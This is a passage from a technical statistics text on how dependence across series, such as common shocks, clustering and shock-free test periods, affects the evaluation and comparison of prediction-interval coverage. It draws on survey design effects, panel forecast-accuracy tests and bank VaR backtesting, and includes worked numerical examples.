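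Suppose each interval has a 90% chance of a hit given the past of all the series, not just its own. Hits on different days are then uncorrelated, even for different stocks, because the chance of a hit tomorrow is 90% whatever happened today. This stronger condition still allows any degree of positive correlation between different stocks' hits on the same day.

### The variance factor

The cost of this correlation is easy to calculate. Each hit has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and two hits on the same date have covariance $\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\rho$ is the hit correlation. The sum of $n$ hits on one date contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the coverage rate $\bar C_t$ on date $t$ has variance

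$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar C_t) = \frac{n\,\alpha(1-\alpha) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n^2} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

If hits on different dates are uncorrelated, averaging over $M$ dates divides this by $M$. The naive variance is therefore too small by the variance factor $1+(n-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of series by this factor gives the effective number of series,

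$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which is the number of independent series that would give an equally precise average.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula. A handbook from the UN Statistics Division credits Kish (1965) with the term "design effect" for the variance of an estimate from a complex sample divided by its variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For people sampled in clusters, such as villages, PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* gives this ratio as $1+(n-1)r$, where $n$ is the cluster size and $r$ the correlation within clusters. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University teaching notes, if husband and wife are always exactly the same age, a sample of $m$ couples gives only as much information about the share of the population over 65 as a sample of $m$ people. In a panel of forecasts, each date is a cluster and the series are its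 members.

The variance of $\bar C_t$ can also be written as $\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\rho + (1-\rho)/n\right]$. Adding series shrinks $(1-\rho)/n$ but not $\rho$, so when $\rho$ is positive, the effective number of series cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

| Hit correlation $\rho$ | 10 series | 90 series | 500 series | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 32 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
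| 0.16 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.32 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Even a hit correlation of 0.02, which would be hard to notice in any one pair of series, nearly triples the variance of an average over 90 series. At a correlation of 0.16, going from 90 to 500 series barely reduces the variance, while doubling the number of dates still halves it.

The formula holds exactly with the average hit correlation over all pairs, so the correlation need not be the same for every pair. Suppose 90 stocks belong to nine industries of ten, with a hit correlation of 0.3 within an industry and 0.1 between industries. Each stock has nine partners at 0.3 and 80 at 0.1, so its correlations sum to 2.7 + 8 = 10.7 and the variance factor is 1 + 10.7 = 11.7. The pairs in different industries contribute about three times as much as the pairs in the same industry, despite their weaker correlation, because there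 are many more of them.

In the invented grid of four stocks over six days, coverage by day was 100%, 75%, 100%, 0%, 75% and 100%. The variance of these rates is 0.125. If hits were independent across the four stocks, each with a probability of 75%, the variance would be 0.047. The observed variance is about 2.7 times as large, which implies a hit correlation of 0.56 and 1.5 effective series. Adjusting for this puts the overall coverage of 75% one and a half standard errors below nominal instead of two and a half. Six days are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the correction is in the right direction.

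### From correlated errors to correlated hits

People usually know much more about the correlation of returns or forecast errors than about the correlation of hits. If the errors are normal, their correlation determines the correlation of hits. The table assumes that every pair of series has the same error correlation, and it treats 90% intervals separately from their lower violations, which have a probability of 5%.

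| Correlation of errors | Hit correlation | Effective number of 90 series | Correlation of lower violations | Effective number of 90 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 57 | 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.10 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.9 | 0.20 | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 2.7 |

With an error correlation of 0.5, two series both miss on 2.5% of dates, compared with 1% if they were independent. The resulting hit correlation of 0.16 multiplies the variance of the average coverage rate by about 15, so the year's 22,500 forecasts are equivalent to about 1,470 independent ones. The naive test at the 5% level then rejects correct intervals 62% of the time.

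Hits are less correlated than errors because a hit records only whether an error was large, and most errors are not. One-sided violations are more correlated than all misses taken together because they keep the direction of the error. A shock that pushes both series down makes a lower violation more likely for each and an upper violation less likely, and the two effects partly cancel when all misses are counted. Both series fall below their intervals on 1.2% of dates, nearly five times the 0.25% expected under independence. A panel large enough to check coverage may therefore be too small to check one tail.

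Shared volatility raises the hit correlation further. The earlier fixed interval of ±2.18% covers 97% of outcomes on calm days and 62% on turbulent ones. If nobody can tell the evening before which kind of day is coming, the interval is correct every day, with an overall hit probability of 90%.

Suppose the same interval forecast is applied to many stocks that share calm and turbulent days but whose returns are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between any two returns is zero, because one stock's rise does not help predict whether another rose. But a miss by one stock suggests that the day was turbulent, which makes a miss by another more likely. The hit correlation is 0.22, and 90 such stocks are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones. If returns also have a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of day, the hit correlation is 0.32, twice its value without common volatility, and the equivalent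 number of independent stocks is 3.

Fat-tailed distributions often make interval misses coincide even when the series are uncorrelated. *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (2012) studies pairs of returns under a bivariate $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which one random factor scales both returns. In its plots, losses beyond both limits become more frequent as the correlation parameter rises. Even when that parameter is zero, joint misses are more frequent than they would be under independence, and 90% intervals would have a hit correlation of about 0.23.

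A forecaster who could predict the turbulent days would remove the part of the hit correlation that comes from volatility, leaving 0.16 in the example with correlated returns. So if a method reacts slowly to market-wide changes in volatility, its misses cluster over time and its average coverage over many series is less reliable as evidence.

### A test period without a shock

The variance factor describes the spread of average coverage over many possible histories, but an evaluator has only one. When rare, large shocks cause most of the dependence, that history may contain none of them.

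Suppose a forecaster issues one 90% interval a year for each of 100 series, such as growth in 100 industries. In one year out of ten, at random, a shock hits and 60% of the series miss their intervals. In the other years 4.4% miss. Nobody can predict the shock, so each interval's miss probability is $0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 4.4\% \approx 10\%$. The intervals therefore meet the strictest standard, correct conditional coverage for every series at every date.

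An evaluator tests them on five years of data, or 500 forecasts. These are the possible results, ignoring the small random variation between series.

| Shocks in the five years | Probability | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 95.6% |
| One | 33% | 84.4% |
| Two | 7% | 73.3% |
| Three or more | 1% | 62% or less |

The true coverage is 90%, but no row of the table is close to it. The most likely result, 95.6%, is more than four standard errors above nominal under the naive formula, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. An evaluator using that formula would conclude that the intervals are much too wide.

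A forecaster who acted on that conclusion would make the intervals too short. If errors in calm years are normally distributed, shortening the intervals by 18% would bring coverage in those years down to 90%. But the shorter intervals would miss at least 60% of series in a shock year, so their true coverage would be at most 85%.

The hit correlation in this example is 0.31, so the 100 series carry about as much information as 3.2 independent ones. The 500 forecasts estimate coverage only as precisely as 16 independent forecasts would, and the true standard error of the average is 7.5 points. An evaluator with data from only the five calm years could not discover this, because the series miss independently in those years and an estimate of $\rho$ would be close to zero. A correction based on the dependence observed in the test period cannot account for a shock that did not occur in that period.

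Adding series would not help, because the chance of a period without a shock is 59% whether there are 100 series or 10,000. A longer record would help, because that chance falls to 35% over ten years and 12% over twenty.

Bank risk models in the 2000s followed a similar pattern. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that the value-at-risk figures of a number of large banks were highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that during it losses exceeded them too often and in clusters. Unlike the pure surprise in the example, the crisis was partly predictable, since models that updated their volatility estimates had fewer excess violations. But a test on the years before the crisis would have suggested that the banks were holding too much capital.

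Dependence also changes over time. *Amortized Vine Copulas for High-Dimensional Density and Information Estimation* (2026) tracks it for the daily returns of the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, with a model refitted every five days to the latest 252 trading days. The measure is how much better the model fits a typical day's returns than one that treats the stocks as independent. It was 86 nats (a logarithmic unit) for the year ending in late 2020, which includes the pandemic crash. It fell to 48 by early 2025, apart from a temporary rise to 77 in early 2023, and later recovered to between 55 and 59. These figures do not convert directly into hit correlations, and the model is scored on the data it was fitted to, but they suggest that an effective number of series calculated from a calm year could be too high for the next crisis.

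### Three objections

Dependence does not bias the average. Every cell has an expected value of $1-\alpha$, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whatever the correlations. In the example, the probability-weighted average of the results in the table is 90%. Someone might conclude that average coverage remains a fair measure and only becomes less precise.

That is true across many possible histories, but it is of little help to an evaluator who has only one. The distribution in the example is also lopsided. Average coverage is above the true value 59% of the time, by a moderate amount, and below it 41% of the time, often by a lot. A typical test therefore overstates the forecaster's coverage, even though tests do not overstate it on average.

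Dependence can make a good method look bad and a bad one look good, so good measured coverage over a large panel is not enough to conclude that a method is probably good. The correct intervals above show coverage of 84.4% or less in 41% of five-year tests, which would be a decisive failure under the naive formula. Barigozzi and Hallin similarly note that, for their stock returns, many rejections across series need not mean bad forecasts. A worse method that misses 80% of series in shock years and 7.8% in other years has a true coverage of 85%, but in a five-year test without a shock it covers 92.2% of outcomes and looks slightly cautious.

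The third objection, that common shocks should cancel when two methods are compared on the same outcomes, is the strongest, because evaluators often want to know which of two methods is better. Pairing does remove any part of a shock that affects both methods equally. If the intervals from both methods missed exactly the same cells, the difference in coverage would be zero in every sample, however strong the dependence.

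But the methods being compared may differ most in shock years. Suppose method A is the correct method from the example, with miss rates of 60% in shock years and 4.4% in others. Method B has miss rates of 30% in shock years and 7.8% in others, so its true coverage is also 90%.

| Five-year test | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 95.6% | 92.2% | A higher by 3.3 points |
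| One shock | 84.4% | 87.8% | B higher by 3.3 points |

The methods have the same true coverage, but the sign of the measured difference depends on whether the period contains a shock. Between periods with and without a shock, A's coverage changes by 11.1 points and the difference between the methods changes by 6.7 points. Pairing therefore removes some of the common shock's effect, but the remaining change is more than half of A's. The 500 paired cells are no more independent than the 500 original ones, so a comparison also needs a test that treats each date as one unit.

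### Errors that cancel without any dependence

An average coverage rate can also mislead when all the series are independent, because coverage is too high for some and too low for others. A longer record reduces the noise from common shocks but does not fix this. If coverage is 99% for half the series and 81% for the other half, the average stays at 90% however long the record is.

The simulation study *Foundation or Formula?* shows how large such cancelling errors can be. It uses 200 separately generated series for each of 36 scenarios (nine kinds of process at four series lengths), so no common shock connects them. The average coverage of TimesFM-3's 80% intervals was close to nominal at every length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%.

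A method can have better average coverage but worse coverage in a typical scenario. Across all scenarios, intervals from an automatic version of ARIMA, a standard family of statistical forecasting models, covered 79.4% of outcomes and TimesFM-3's covered 81.4%, so ARIMA's average was closer to the nominal 80%. But the average distance from 80% within individual scenarios was 6.6 points for ARIMA, 4.7 for TimesFM-3 and 14.4 for the simplest method, which repeats the value from the previous season.

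Part of any such distance is due to chance. Each scenario has 200 independent series with forecasts for 12 steps ahead. Even if the 12 intervals for each series always all covered or all missed, the standard error for one scenario would be at most 2.8 points, and a perfect method would show an average distance of no more than 2.3 points. TimesFM-3's average distance is 4.7 points, about twice that, so most of its scenarios probably have real coverage errors, although these errors are smaller than its competitors'.

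How much the errors cancel also depends on the mix of series, which the evaluator chooses. The study gave nine processes equal weight, a mix that no real collection of series has. On 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 76.5% of outcomes. Averaging over forecast horizons can also hide errors. In a version of the simulation that ran to 48 steps, TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over the last 24, and ARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

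Reporting coverage by group makes these errors visible, but an evaluator has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because among many groups a few will look bad by chance.

### Coverage across series and coverage over time

The grid's row and column averages correspond to what *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) calls cross-sectional and longitudinal validity. An interval method is cross-sectionally valid if, at any given date, the interval for a randomly drawn series has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of containing the outcome. It is longitudinally valid if, for practically every individual series, each interval after some starting point has at least that chance given the series' own history.

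One example is a patient's white blood cell count after an antibiotic. At the first visit the doctor has no history for this patient, so only a cross-sectional guarantee is possible. If the method has 90% validity, about 90% of new patients will have a first count inside their interval. This guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage for a minority group could be much lower. At later visits the patient would want an interval that is right for them in particular.

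Coverage by row and coverage by column can differ completely. Suppose a method always covers 90% of patients and never covers the other 10%. Every column (date) of the grid then shows 90%, but every row (patient) shows 100% or 0%. The dependence runs along the rows, so the dates are copies of one another and extra visits add no information about coverage. Now suppose a method covers every stock on 90% of days and no stock on the other 10%. Every row then shows 90%, every column shows 100% or 0%, and extra stocks add no information about coverage.

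Lin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee longitudinal validity for every possible distribution and also give useful intervals. They alter the true distribution in a region of almost no probability, so that the outcome there can lie anywhere on the number line. A finite record is not enough to rule out the altered distribution. A method that guarantees coverage under all distributions must therefore achieve it under this one too, which makes its expected interval length infinite.

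Cross-sectional validity avoids this because it requires only that the series be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. If each series is a patient, a forecaster can use past errors on other patients to set the interval for a new one. Lin and colleagues build a method that keeps this guarantee and uses each series' own history to improve coverage over time. They report that an earlier method with the same guarantee gave some series too little coverage and others too much.

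Exchangeable series need not be independent. Stocks with equal volatility and the same correlation between every pair are exchangeable, and so are the 100 series in the calm-window example. Its intervals are cross-sectionally valid, because a randomly chosen series has a 90% chance of a hit each year. Yet the share of series covered in a given year is either about 95.6% or about 40%. For independent patients, the share covered at one visit approaches 90% as the number of patients grows. A guarantee across series is therefore a weaker guide to coverage on any one date when the series share shocks.

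Some methods can adjust an interval to a shock on the target date itself. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, estimate, for example, what would have happened in a state that adopted a policy if it had not adopted it. They hide the relevant outcomes of each state without the policy in turn, predict them by the same rule, and use the errors to set the interval. Some of these errors come from the target date, so a nationwide shock that makes the predictions worse on that date also widens the interval. A forecaster cannot do this, because the interval is due before the other series have outcomes for the target date.

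Average coverage can hide poorly covered series in real panels too. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), all but one method reached the nominal level on average on the real panels, so the methods differed much more in tail coverage, the coverage of the worst-covered cases, than in average coverage. The method with the best tail coverage also varied its interval widths the most on nearly every panel. On the real panels, its average width was within the range of the other methods that reached the nominal level, so it seems to have widened intervals where needed and narrowed them elsewhere.

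Measures of the worst-covered series need a benchmark, because some series will always have low coverage by luck. If every series has a true coverage of 90% and 100 independent forecasts, the tenth of the series with the lowest observed coverage will average about 85%.

### Joint coverage

A bank that holds 90 stocks, or a central bank that publishes a path of forecasts for the next twelve months, may care more about joint coverage, which is how often all the intervals contain their outcomes at once. In the invented grid, all four stocks hit only on days 1, 3 and 6, so joint coverage was 50% while average coverage was 75%.

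Positive dependence between series makes an average coverage rate less precise but usually raises joint coverage, the share of days on which all the intervals hold. Suppose 90% intervals have correct coverage for each of the 90 stocks that Barigozzi and Hallin studied. Joint coverage would be close to 90% if the intervals depended only on shocks common to all stocks, and less than 0.01% if they depended only on shocks specific to each stock. With normal errors correlated at 0.5, it would be about 4.5%.

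To raise joint coverage, a forecaster has to widen every interval. The Bonferroni method gives each of the 90 intervals a miss probability of $\alpha/90$, which guarantees joint coverage of at least 90% under any dependence. For normal errors, the intervals then extend 3.26 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.645, so they are almost twice as long. When the series move together, shorter intervals would be enough for 90% joint coverage.

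A bootstrap method by Wolf and Wunderli (2015) uses the dependence to shorten the intervals. For a path of forecasts $\hat y(h)$ with standard errors $\hat\sigma(h)$ at horizons $h$, the bands are $\hat y(h) \pm d\,\hat\sigma(h)$, with the same multiplier $d$ at every horizon. To find $d$, the forecaster resamples past errors in blocks, divides each by its standard error, records the largest absolute value along each path, and takes the 90% quantile of these maxima. For 12 horizons with normal errors, $d$ would be 2.62 if the errors were independent and 1.645 if they were identical after scaling, so a strongly dependent path needs much narrower bands than an independent one.

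Ostrihoň and Fišera (2024), in *Constructing Prediction Regions for Exchange Rate Path Forecasts*, compared this bootstrap method with the simultaneous regions of Jordà and colleagues (2013) on consensus forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate. They scored each method by the share of paths with at least one miss. On 40 paths the bootstrap bands clearly did better than the original simultaneous regions, and a correction for past coverage errors narrowed the gap. The bootstrap bands were generally more reliable, but the ranking changed with the size and choice of the evaluation sample. No method consistently gave the right coverage conditional on earlier results.

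Forty paths provide very little evidence about joint coverage. Each path counts as one success or failure, however many horizons it has, so at the 90% level the standard error of the estimated coverage rate would be 4.7 percentage points even if the paths were independent. Similarly, intervals for 90 stocks on one day provide a single observation of whether every interval contained its realized value.

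## Testing and comparing methods across dependent series

A common shock affects many series on the same date, so the simplest correction is to treat each date as one observation. An evaluator averages the hits over the $n$ series at each of the $M$ dates and tests whether the mean of these averages, $\bar C_1, \dots, \bar C_M$, differs from the nominal coverage.

### One number per date

If the date averages are uncorrelated over time, the standard error of the overall coverage rate $\bar C$ is $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $M$ averages. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the hit correlation, because the squared deviation of a date average already contains the product for every pair of hits on that date:

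$$(\bar C_t-\bar C)^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(H_{it}-\bar C)(H_{jt}-\bar C).$$

Econometricians call this clustering by date.

In a made-up example, 90% intervals for ten stocks over 20 days have 10, 9, 10, 8, 9, 10, 9, 2, 4 and 7 daily hits in the first ten days and 9, 8, 10, 9, 10, 8, 9, 10, 9 and 8 in the last ten. The total is 168 hits out of 200, or 84%. The strength of the evidence against the intervals depends on what counts as an independent observation.

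| Assumption | Standard error | Distance from 90%, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent cells | 2.1 points | −2.83 | 0.005 |
| 20 independent dates | 4.6 points | −1.30 | 0.21 |
| 20 dates with serial correlation | 5.6 points | −1.07 | 0.30 |

The last row allows for the fact that the three worst days came one after another. It uses the Newey–West formula, which adds the covariances between nearby dates with weights that decline with distance:

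$$\hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{J}\Big)\hat\gamma_j .$$

$\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between date averages $j$ days apart, and the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat V/M}$. In the example, $J = 3$, so the weights are 2/3 for adjacent days and 1/3 for days two apart.

If every interval has the right coverage given the past of all the series, the date averages for one-day-ahead forecasts are uncorrelated over time, so the middle row is enough. An evaluator who wants to test only average coverage, or whose forecasts overlap, needs the last row.

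### Resampling whole dates

A bootstrap can estimate the same uncertainty. The evaluator resamples the 20 dates with replacement, keeps all ten hit-or-miss results for each date drawn, and computes the overall coverage. Over thousands of repetitions, these coverage rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, close to the 4.6 from the formula. Drawing the 200 results one by one would give a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, because misses from the same day would no longer be drawn together. Drawing blocks of consecutive dates also preserves runs of days with many misses.

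The date bootstrap works for statistics that have no simple standard error, such as the median coverage across stocks or the average coverage of the worst tenth. To compare two methods, the evaluator draws the same dates for both.

Neither approach works well with very few dates, partly because $s$ is uncertain. With ten normally distributed date averages, a test that uses the usual critical value of 1.96 rejects a true null hypothesis 8.2% of the time instead of 5%. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, correct this by using Student's t distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. In their simulations, this version had the right size even with ten dates. The correction assumes one-step forecasts without serial correlation.

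A record with no shock is a worse problem. In the earlier example of 100 industries with a shock one year in ten, 59% of five-year tests contain no shock. In those tests, the five date averages are all close to 95.6%, their mean has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the t-test rejects correct intervals nearly every time. The bootstrap only resamples years in the record, so it cannot draw a shock either. With 50 dates, the chance of a record without a shock falls to 0.5%.

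### Which of two methods covers more often

McNemar's test compares the coverage of two methods on the same outcomes. The table shows an invented record for one series over 250 dates.

| | B covered | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A covered | 222 | 3 |
| A missed | 16 | 9 |

The two methods have the same coverage probability exactly when "only A covered" is as likely as "only B covered". The dates on which both covered or both missed say nothing about the difference, so the test uses only the other 19:

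$$\frac{(3-16)^2}{3+16}=8.9 .$$

This gives a p-value of 0.003 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. An exact calculation, which treats the 19 dates as coin flips, gives 0.004.

The test favours B, but A covered 225 of 250 outcomes, which matches the nominal 90%. B covered 238, or 95.2%, which is nearly three standard errors too many. McNemar's test compares how often the two methods cover the outcome and ignores how close each is to its stated probability. If B's intervals always contain A's, the test can never favour A, and it will favour an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity over any method that sometimes misses.

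Pooling the cells of a panel in a McNemar test again ignores the dependence between them. Suppose that, for ten stocks over 250 days, A covered and B missed in 60 cells, while B covered and A missed in 100. The pooled McNemar statistic is $40^2/160 = 10$, with a p-value of 0.002. But if 60 of B's 100 cells fall on eight turbulent days, and the other 100 cells are spread over 100 different days, a test on the daily differences in coverage gives a statistic of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.09.

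### Panel tests of equal accuracy

The interval score charges for length as well as misses, so a wide interval does not win automatically. Let $D_{it}$ be method A's score minus method B's for series $i$ at date $t$, let $\bar D_t$ be its average over the series, and let $\bar D$ be the overall average. The test statistic is

$$J=\frac{\bar D}{\sqrt{\hat V/M}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the Newey–West variance of the $\bar D_t$. This is the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test of equal accuracy for a single series, applied to date averages.

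Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, show that $J$ is approximately standard normal when there are many dates and the date averages have only weak serial dependence. They allow any dependence between series on the same date, including dependence caused by common shocks. They use squared forecast errors, but Akgun and colleagues, who study the same statistic, allow any loss function, which would include the interval score.

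Rare dates matter especially under the interval score. Suppose A's 90% intervals extend 0.25 points further than B's on each side. On a day without misses, A's score is 0.5 worse. On a day when every stock falls below both lower bounds, A's penalty is $20 \times 0.25 = 5$ smaller, so its score is 4.5 better. The methods are therefore equally good if such a crash happens on one day in ten and there are no other misses. In a sample without a crash or other misses, A is worse by exactly 0.5 every day, so $\hat V$ is zero and B appears certain to be better. Qu and colleagues assume that the true variance is not close to zero, but $\hat V$ can still be zero in a short sample when this assumption holds.

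Common shocks also matter in real comparisons. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their study, compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The differences in accuracy still moved together across countries, especially around the financial crisis, so pairing had not removed the common shocks.

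In their simulations, two common factors affected the loss differences of all the series, and the two forecasters were equally accurate. At the 5% level, the test that assumed independence rejected equal accuracy in 43% to 48% of samples with ten series and in 79% to 82% with 100 series. The variance factor explains these rates, since the average correlation between two series' loss differences was about 0.59, which implies rejection rates of 43% and 80%. The date-average test rejected in 8% to 10% of samples with ten dates and in about 5% with 100 dates.

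The date-average test loses some power when there are no common shocks. In another design, only neighbouring series were correlated and one forecaster's error variance was 20% larger. With ten series and 100 dates, the date-average test detected the difference in 63.5% of samples, compared with 70.8% for a test that used information on which series were neighbours. This loss is small given that the date-average test remains valid under common shocks.

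#### Blocks of time

When errors are persistent, the Newey–West formula underestimates the variance in short records. Qu and colleagues avoid the formula by splitting the record into $K$ blocks, averaging the loss differences in each block, and applying an ordinary t-test with $K-1$ degrees of freedom to the $K$ averages. The test requires the averages to be approximately normal and independent, but their variances may differ.

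These are the approximate rejection rates in their simulations when the two forecasters were equally accurate. The target is 5%.

| Simulated panel | Test assuming independent series | Date averages with Newey–West | t-test on time blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent series, moderately persistent errors, 50 dates | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Independent series, highly persistent errors, 50 dates | 25% | 25% | 5% |
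| Common factors in the loss differences, 50 dates | 45–80% | 6–7% | 5% |

When errors were highly persistent, the Newey–West test rejected 11% to 13% of the time even with 1,000 dates. The block t-test was at least as powerful as the other correctly sized tests. One-day-ahead hits and scores usually have little serial correlation, so the date-average test should be adequate for them. The block test is safer for overlapping forecasts.

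Block boundaries should not split a shock. Cutting the 20-day record of hits into five four-day blocks gives block coverage of 92.5%, 75%, 70%, 92.5% and 90%. The t-statistic against 90% is −1.25, with a p-value of 0.28. However, one boundary falls between the two worst days, so the second and third blocks share a shock and are not independent. Longer blocks reduce this dependence but leave fewer observations for the t-test.

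Qu and colleagues also consider a randomization test, which flips the signs of the block averages in every combination. Its p-value is the share of flipped totals that are larger in absolute value than the observed one, so it is zero whenever all the block averages have the same sign. With four blocks that happens by chance in one sample out of eight, so the test cannot hold a 5% level, and the t-test is the better choice for so few blocks.

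#### Groups of series

Two methods can be equally accurate on average even though one is better for banks and the other for utilities. Akgun and colleagues therefore test whether the average loss difference is zero in all $G$ groups. They compute each group's average difference at each date, estimate the variances and covariances of these averages across dates, and combine the averages and estimates in a statistic that is approximately chi-squared with $G$ degrees of freedom. In their simulations with common shocks and two groups, the test rejected a true null hypothesis in 15% to 17% of samples with ten dates and in 5% to 7% of samples with 100 dates.

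Qu and colleagues apply a t-test to the group averages. This test rejects too often when a global shock makes the groups correlated. In one of their simulations, it rejected a true null hypothesis 15% to 20% of the time with five groups and 27% to 29% with ten. Removing the estimated correlation between groups before testing brought the rate back to about 5%.

Akgun and colleagues object that the group t-test uses the average over groups, so opposite differences cancel. When one forecaster was better for half the series and worse by the same amount for the other half, the t-test's power fell towards zero, while their own test detected the difference. Removing the correlation does not answer this objection, because with two groups of equal variance and exactly opposite differences, the transformed averages still cancel.

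In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the chi-squared test rejected a true null hypothesis too often, 25% to 57% of the time, with 50 dates, five or ten groups and moderately persistent errors. The test has to estimate a whole covariance matrix, so it needs many dates per group.

In the earlier version of the study comparing OECD and IMF forecasts, the tests could not reject equal accuracy for the G7 countries or for the rest. An algorithm then sorted the countries into two groups by their loss differences, and every test rejected equal accuracy. Those rejections are weak evidence, because sorting countries this way produces groups that differ even when the forecasters are equally good.

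#### A single date

Qu and colleagues include a test from their earlier work that can compare two methods using only one date but many series. It tests whether the methods were equally accurate given the shocks that occurred, so the series need to be independent only given those shocks. In their simulations it had roughly the right size when the series were independent, and also when both forecasters' errors contained the same common shocks. It had the least power of the tests they compared.

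The result for shared shocks depends on using squared errors. If the two errors are $f+u_1$ and $f+u_2$, the difference of their squares is $u_1^2-u_2^2+2f(u_1-u_2)$. The large term $f^2$ cancels, and the last term averages out across series when $u_1$ and $u_2$ have mean zero. Interval scores lack this cancellation. In the example of the slightly longer intervals, one crash day makes A look much better and one calm day makes B look better, so comparing interval scores on one date shows only which method did better that day.

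Qu and colleagues compared the IMF's growth forecasts with a private survey's over 30 years. They mostly could not reject equal accuracy, but the IMF was relatively more accurate at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008.

### Tests on the whole grid of violations

Comparing two methods does not show whether either is well calibrated. Wied, Weiß and Ziggel (2015), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Forecasts*, propose two tests for the full grid of violations across trading days and a bank's business lines.

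The first test looks for violation rates that change over time. It adds up the violations $r_t$ of all the lines on each day and tracks how far the running total strays from a steady pace:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_r\sqrt{M}}\;\max_{j}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{j} r_t-\frac{j}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} r_t\right| .$$

Here $\hat\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the daily totals, which includes the effect of common shocks. The test rejects at the 5% level above 1.358. A second version compares the running total with the number of violations expected at the nominal rate and rejects above 2.241. For the misses in the 20-day record, the two statistics are 0.69 and 1.45, so neither test rejects. Both tests assume that daily totals are independent over time and have constant variance.

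The second test checks for dependence among violations. The evaluator chooses pairs of lines and lags, computes the covariance between one line's violations and the other's at each lag, and combines these covariances in a chi-squared statistic. With lags of at least one day, the null hypothesis is that past violations do not help predict new ones, but it allows the lines to be correlated on the same day.

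Same-day dependence affects tests for runs of misses much less than it affects average coverage. If the hits of two series have correlation $\rho$ on the same day and are independent over time, the two series' estimated serial covariances have correlation $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.16$ that is only 0.026, so these tests on 90 stocks provide much more separate information than the 90 coverage rates do.

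Wied and colleagues simulated two business lines with 5% VaR violations. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level.

| Fault in the violations | Days | Test for changing rates | Test for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate moves between 2% and 8% | 250 | 26% | 8% |
| Rate moves between 2% and 8% | 1,000 | 93% | 11% |
| Mild serial dependence | 250 | 6% | 33% |
| Mild serial dependence | 1,000 | 7% | 74% |

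Each test is good at detecting the fault it was designed for and poor at detecting the other. Power is much lower at a 1% violation rate, the usual level for banks. At this level, the test for changing rates detected the equivalent change in the violation rate in only 20% of samples of 1,000 days. The dependence test was also somewhat unreliable, rejecting correct forecasts in up to 9% of samples.

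With a lag of zero, the dependence test checks for correlation on the same day. When returns had a correlation of 0.4, it detected dependence between 5% violations in 56% of 250-day samples. The published rates for 1% violations are identical in every cell, which is probably a misprint, since rarer violations should give less information. Wied and colleagues point out that a rejection at lag zero suggests the bank's business lines offer little diversification, and doesn't necessarily mean that the VaR model is wrong.

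All these simulations use two series. Ninety series would have 8,100 ordered pairs at a single lag, far more than the days in a typical record, so the evaluator would have to test a small selection.

#### Many trading desks

A test of a bank's total profit or loss can miss faults that offset one another, such as one desk understating its risk while another overstates it. Wied and colleagues note that Basel guidelines also ask banks to test some sub-portfolios separately. A joint test of all desks avoids the offsetting problem without requiring many separate tests, but it must allow for dependence between desks.

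Suppose a bank has 40 desks, 250 days of data and 99% VaR forecasts, and violations on different desks have a same-day correlation of 0.1. Normally distributed returns with a correlation of about 0.45 would produce this. The variance factor is 4.9, so a joint test that treats the desks as independent rejects correct models about 38% of the time.

Clustering by date solves this problem, but the test loses power. If ten of the 40 desks have violations 2% of the time and the rest 1%, the average rate is 1.25%. A joint test would detect this about 71% of the time if the desks were independent, but only about 20% of the time with the correlation of 0.1. Even with 100 desks, a quarter of them faulty, it would detect the problem only about 22% of the time. The test can find a fault that affects most desks, but passing it does not show that every desk's forecasts are sound.

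The test can gain power by using where each desk's loss falls within its forecast distribution, rather than only counting violations. It can give more weight to the tail and average the results over desks at each date. A loss just inside the limit then also provides information, as it does in the tests with several thresholds for one portfolio.

### Many separate tests

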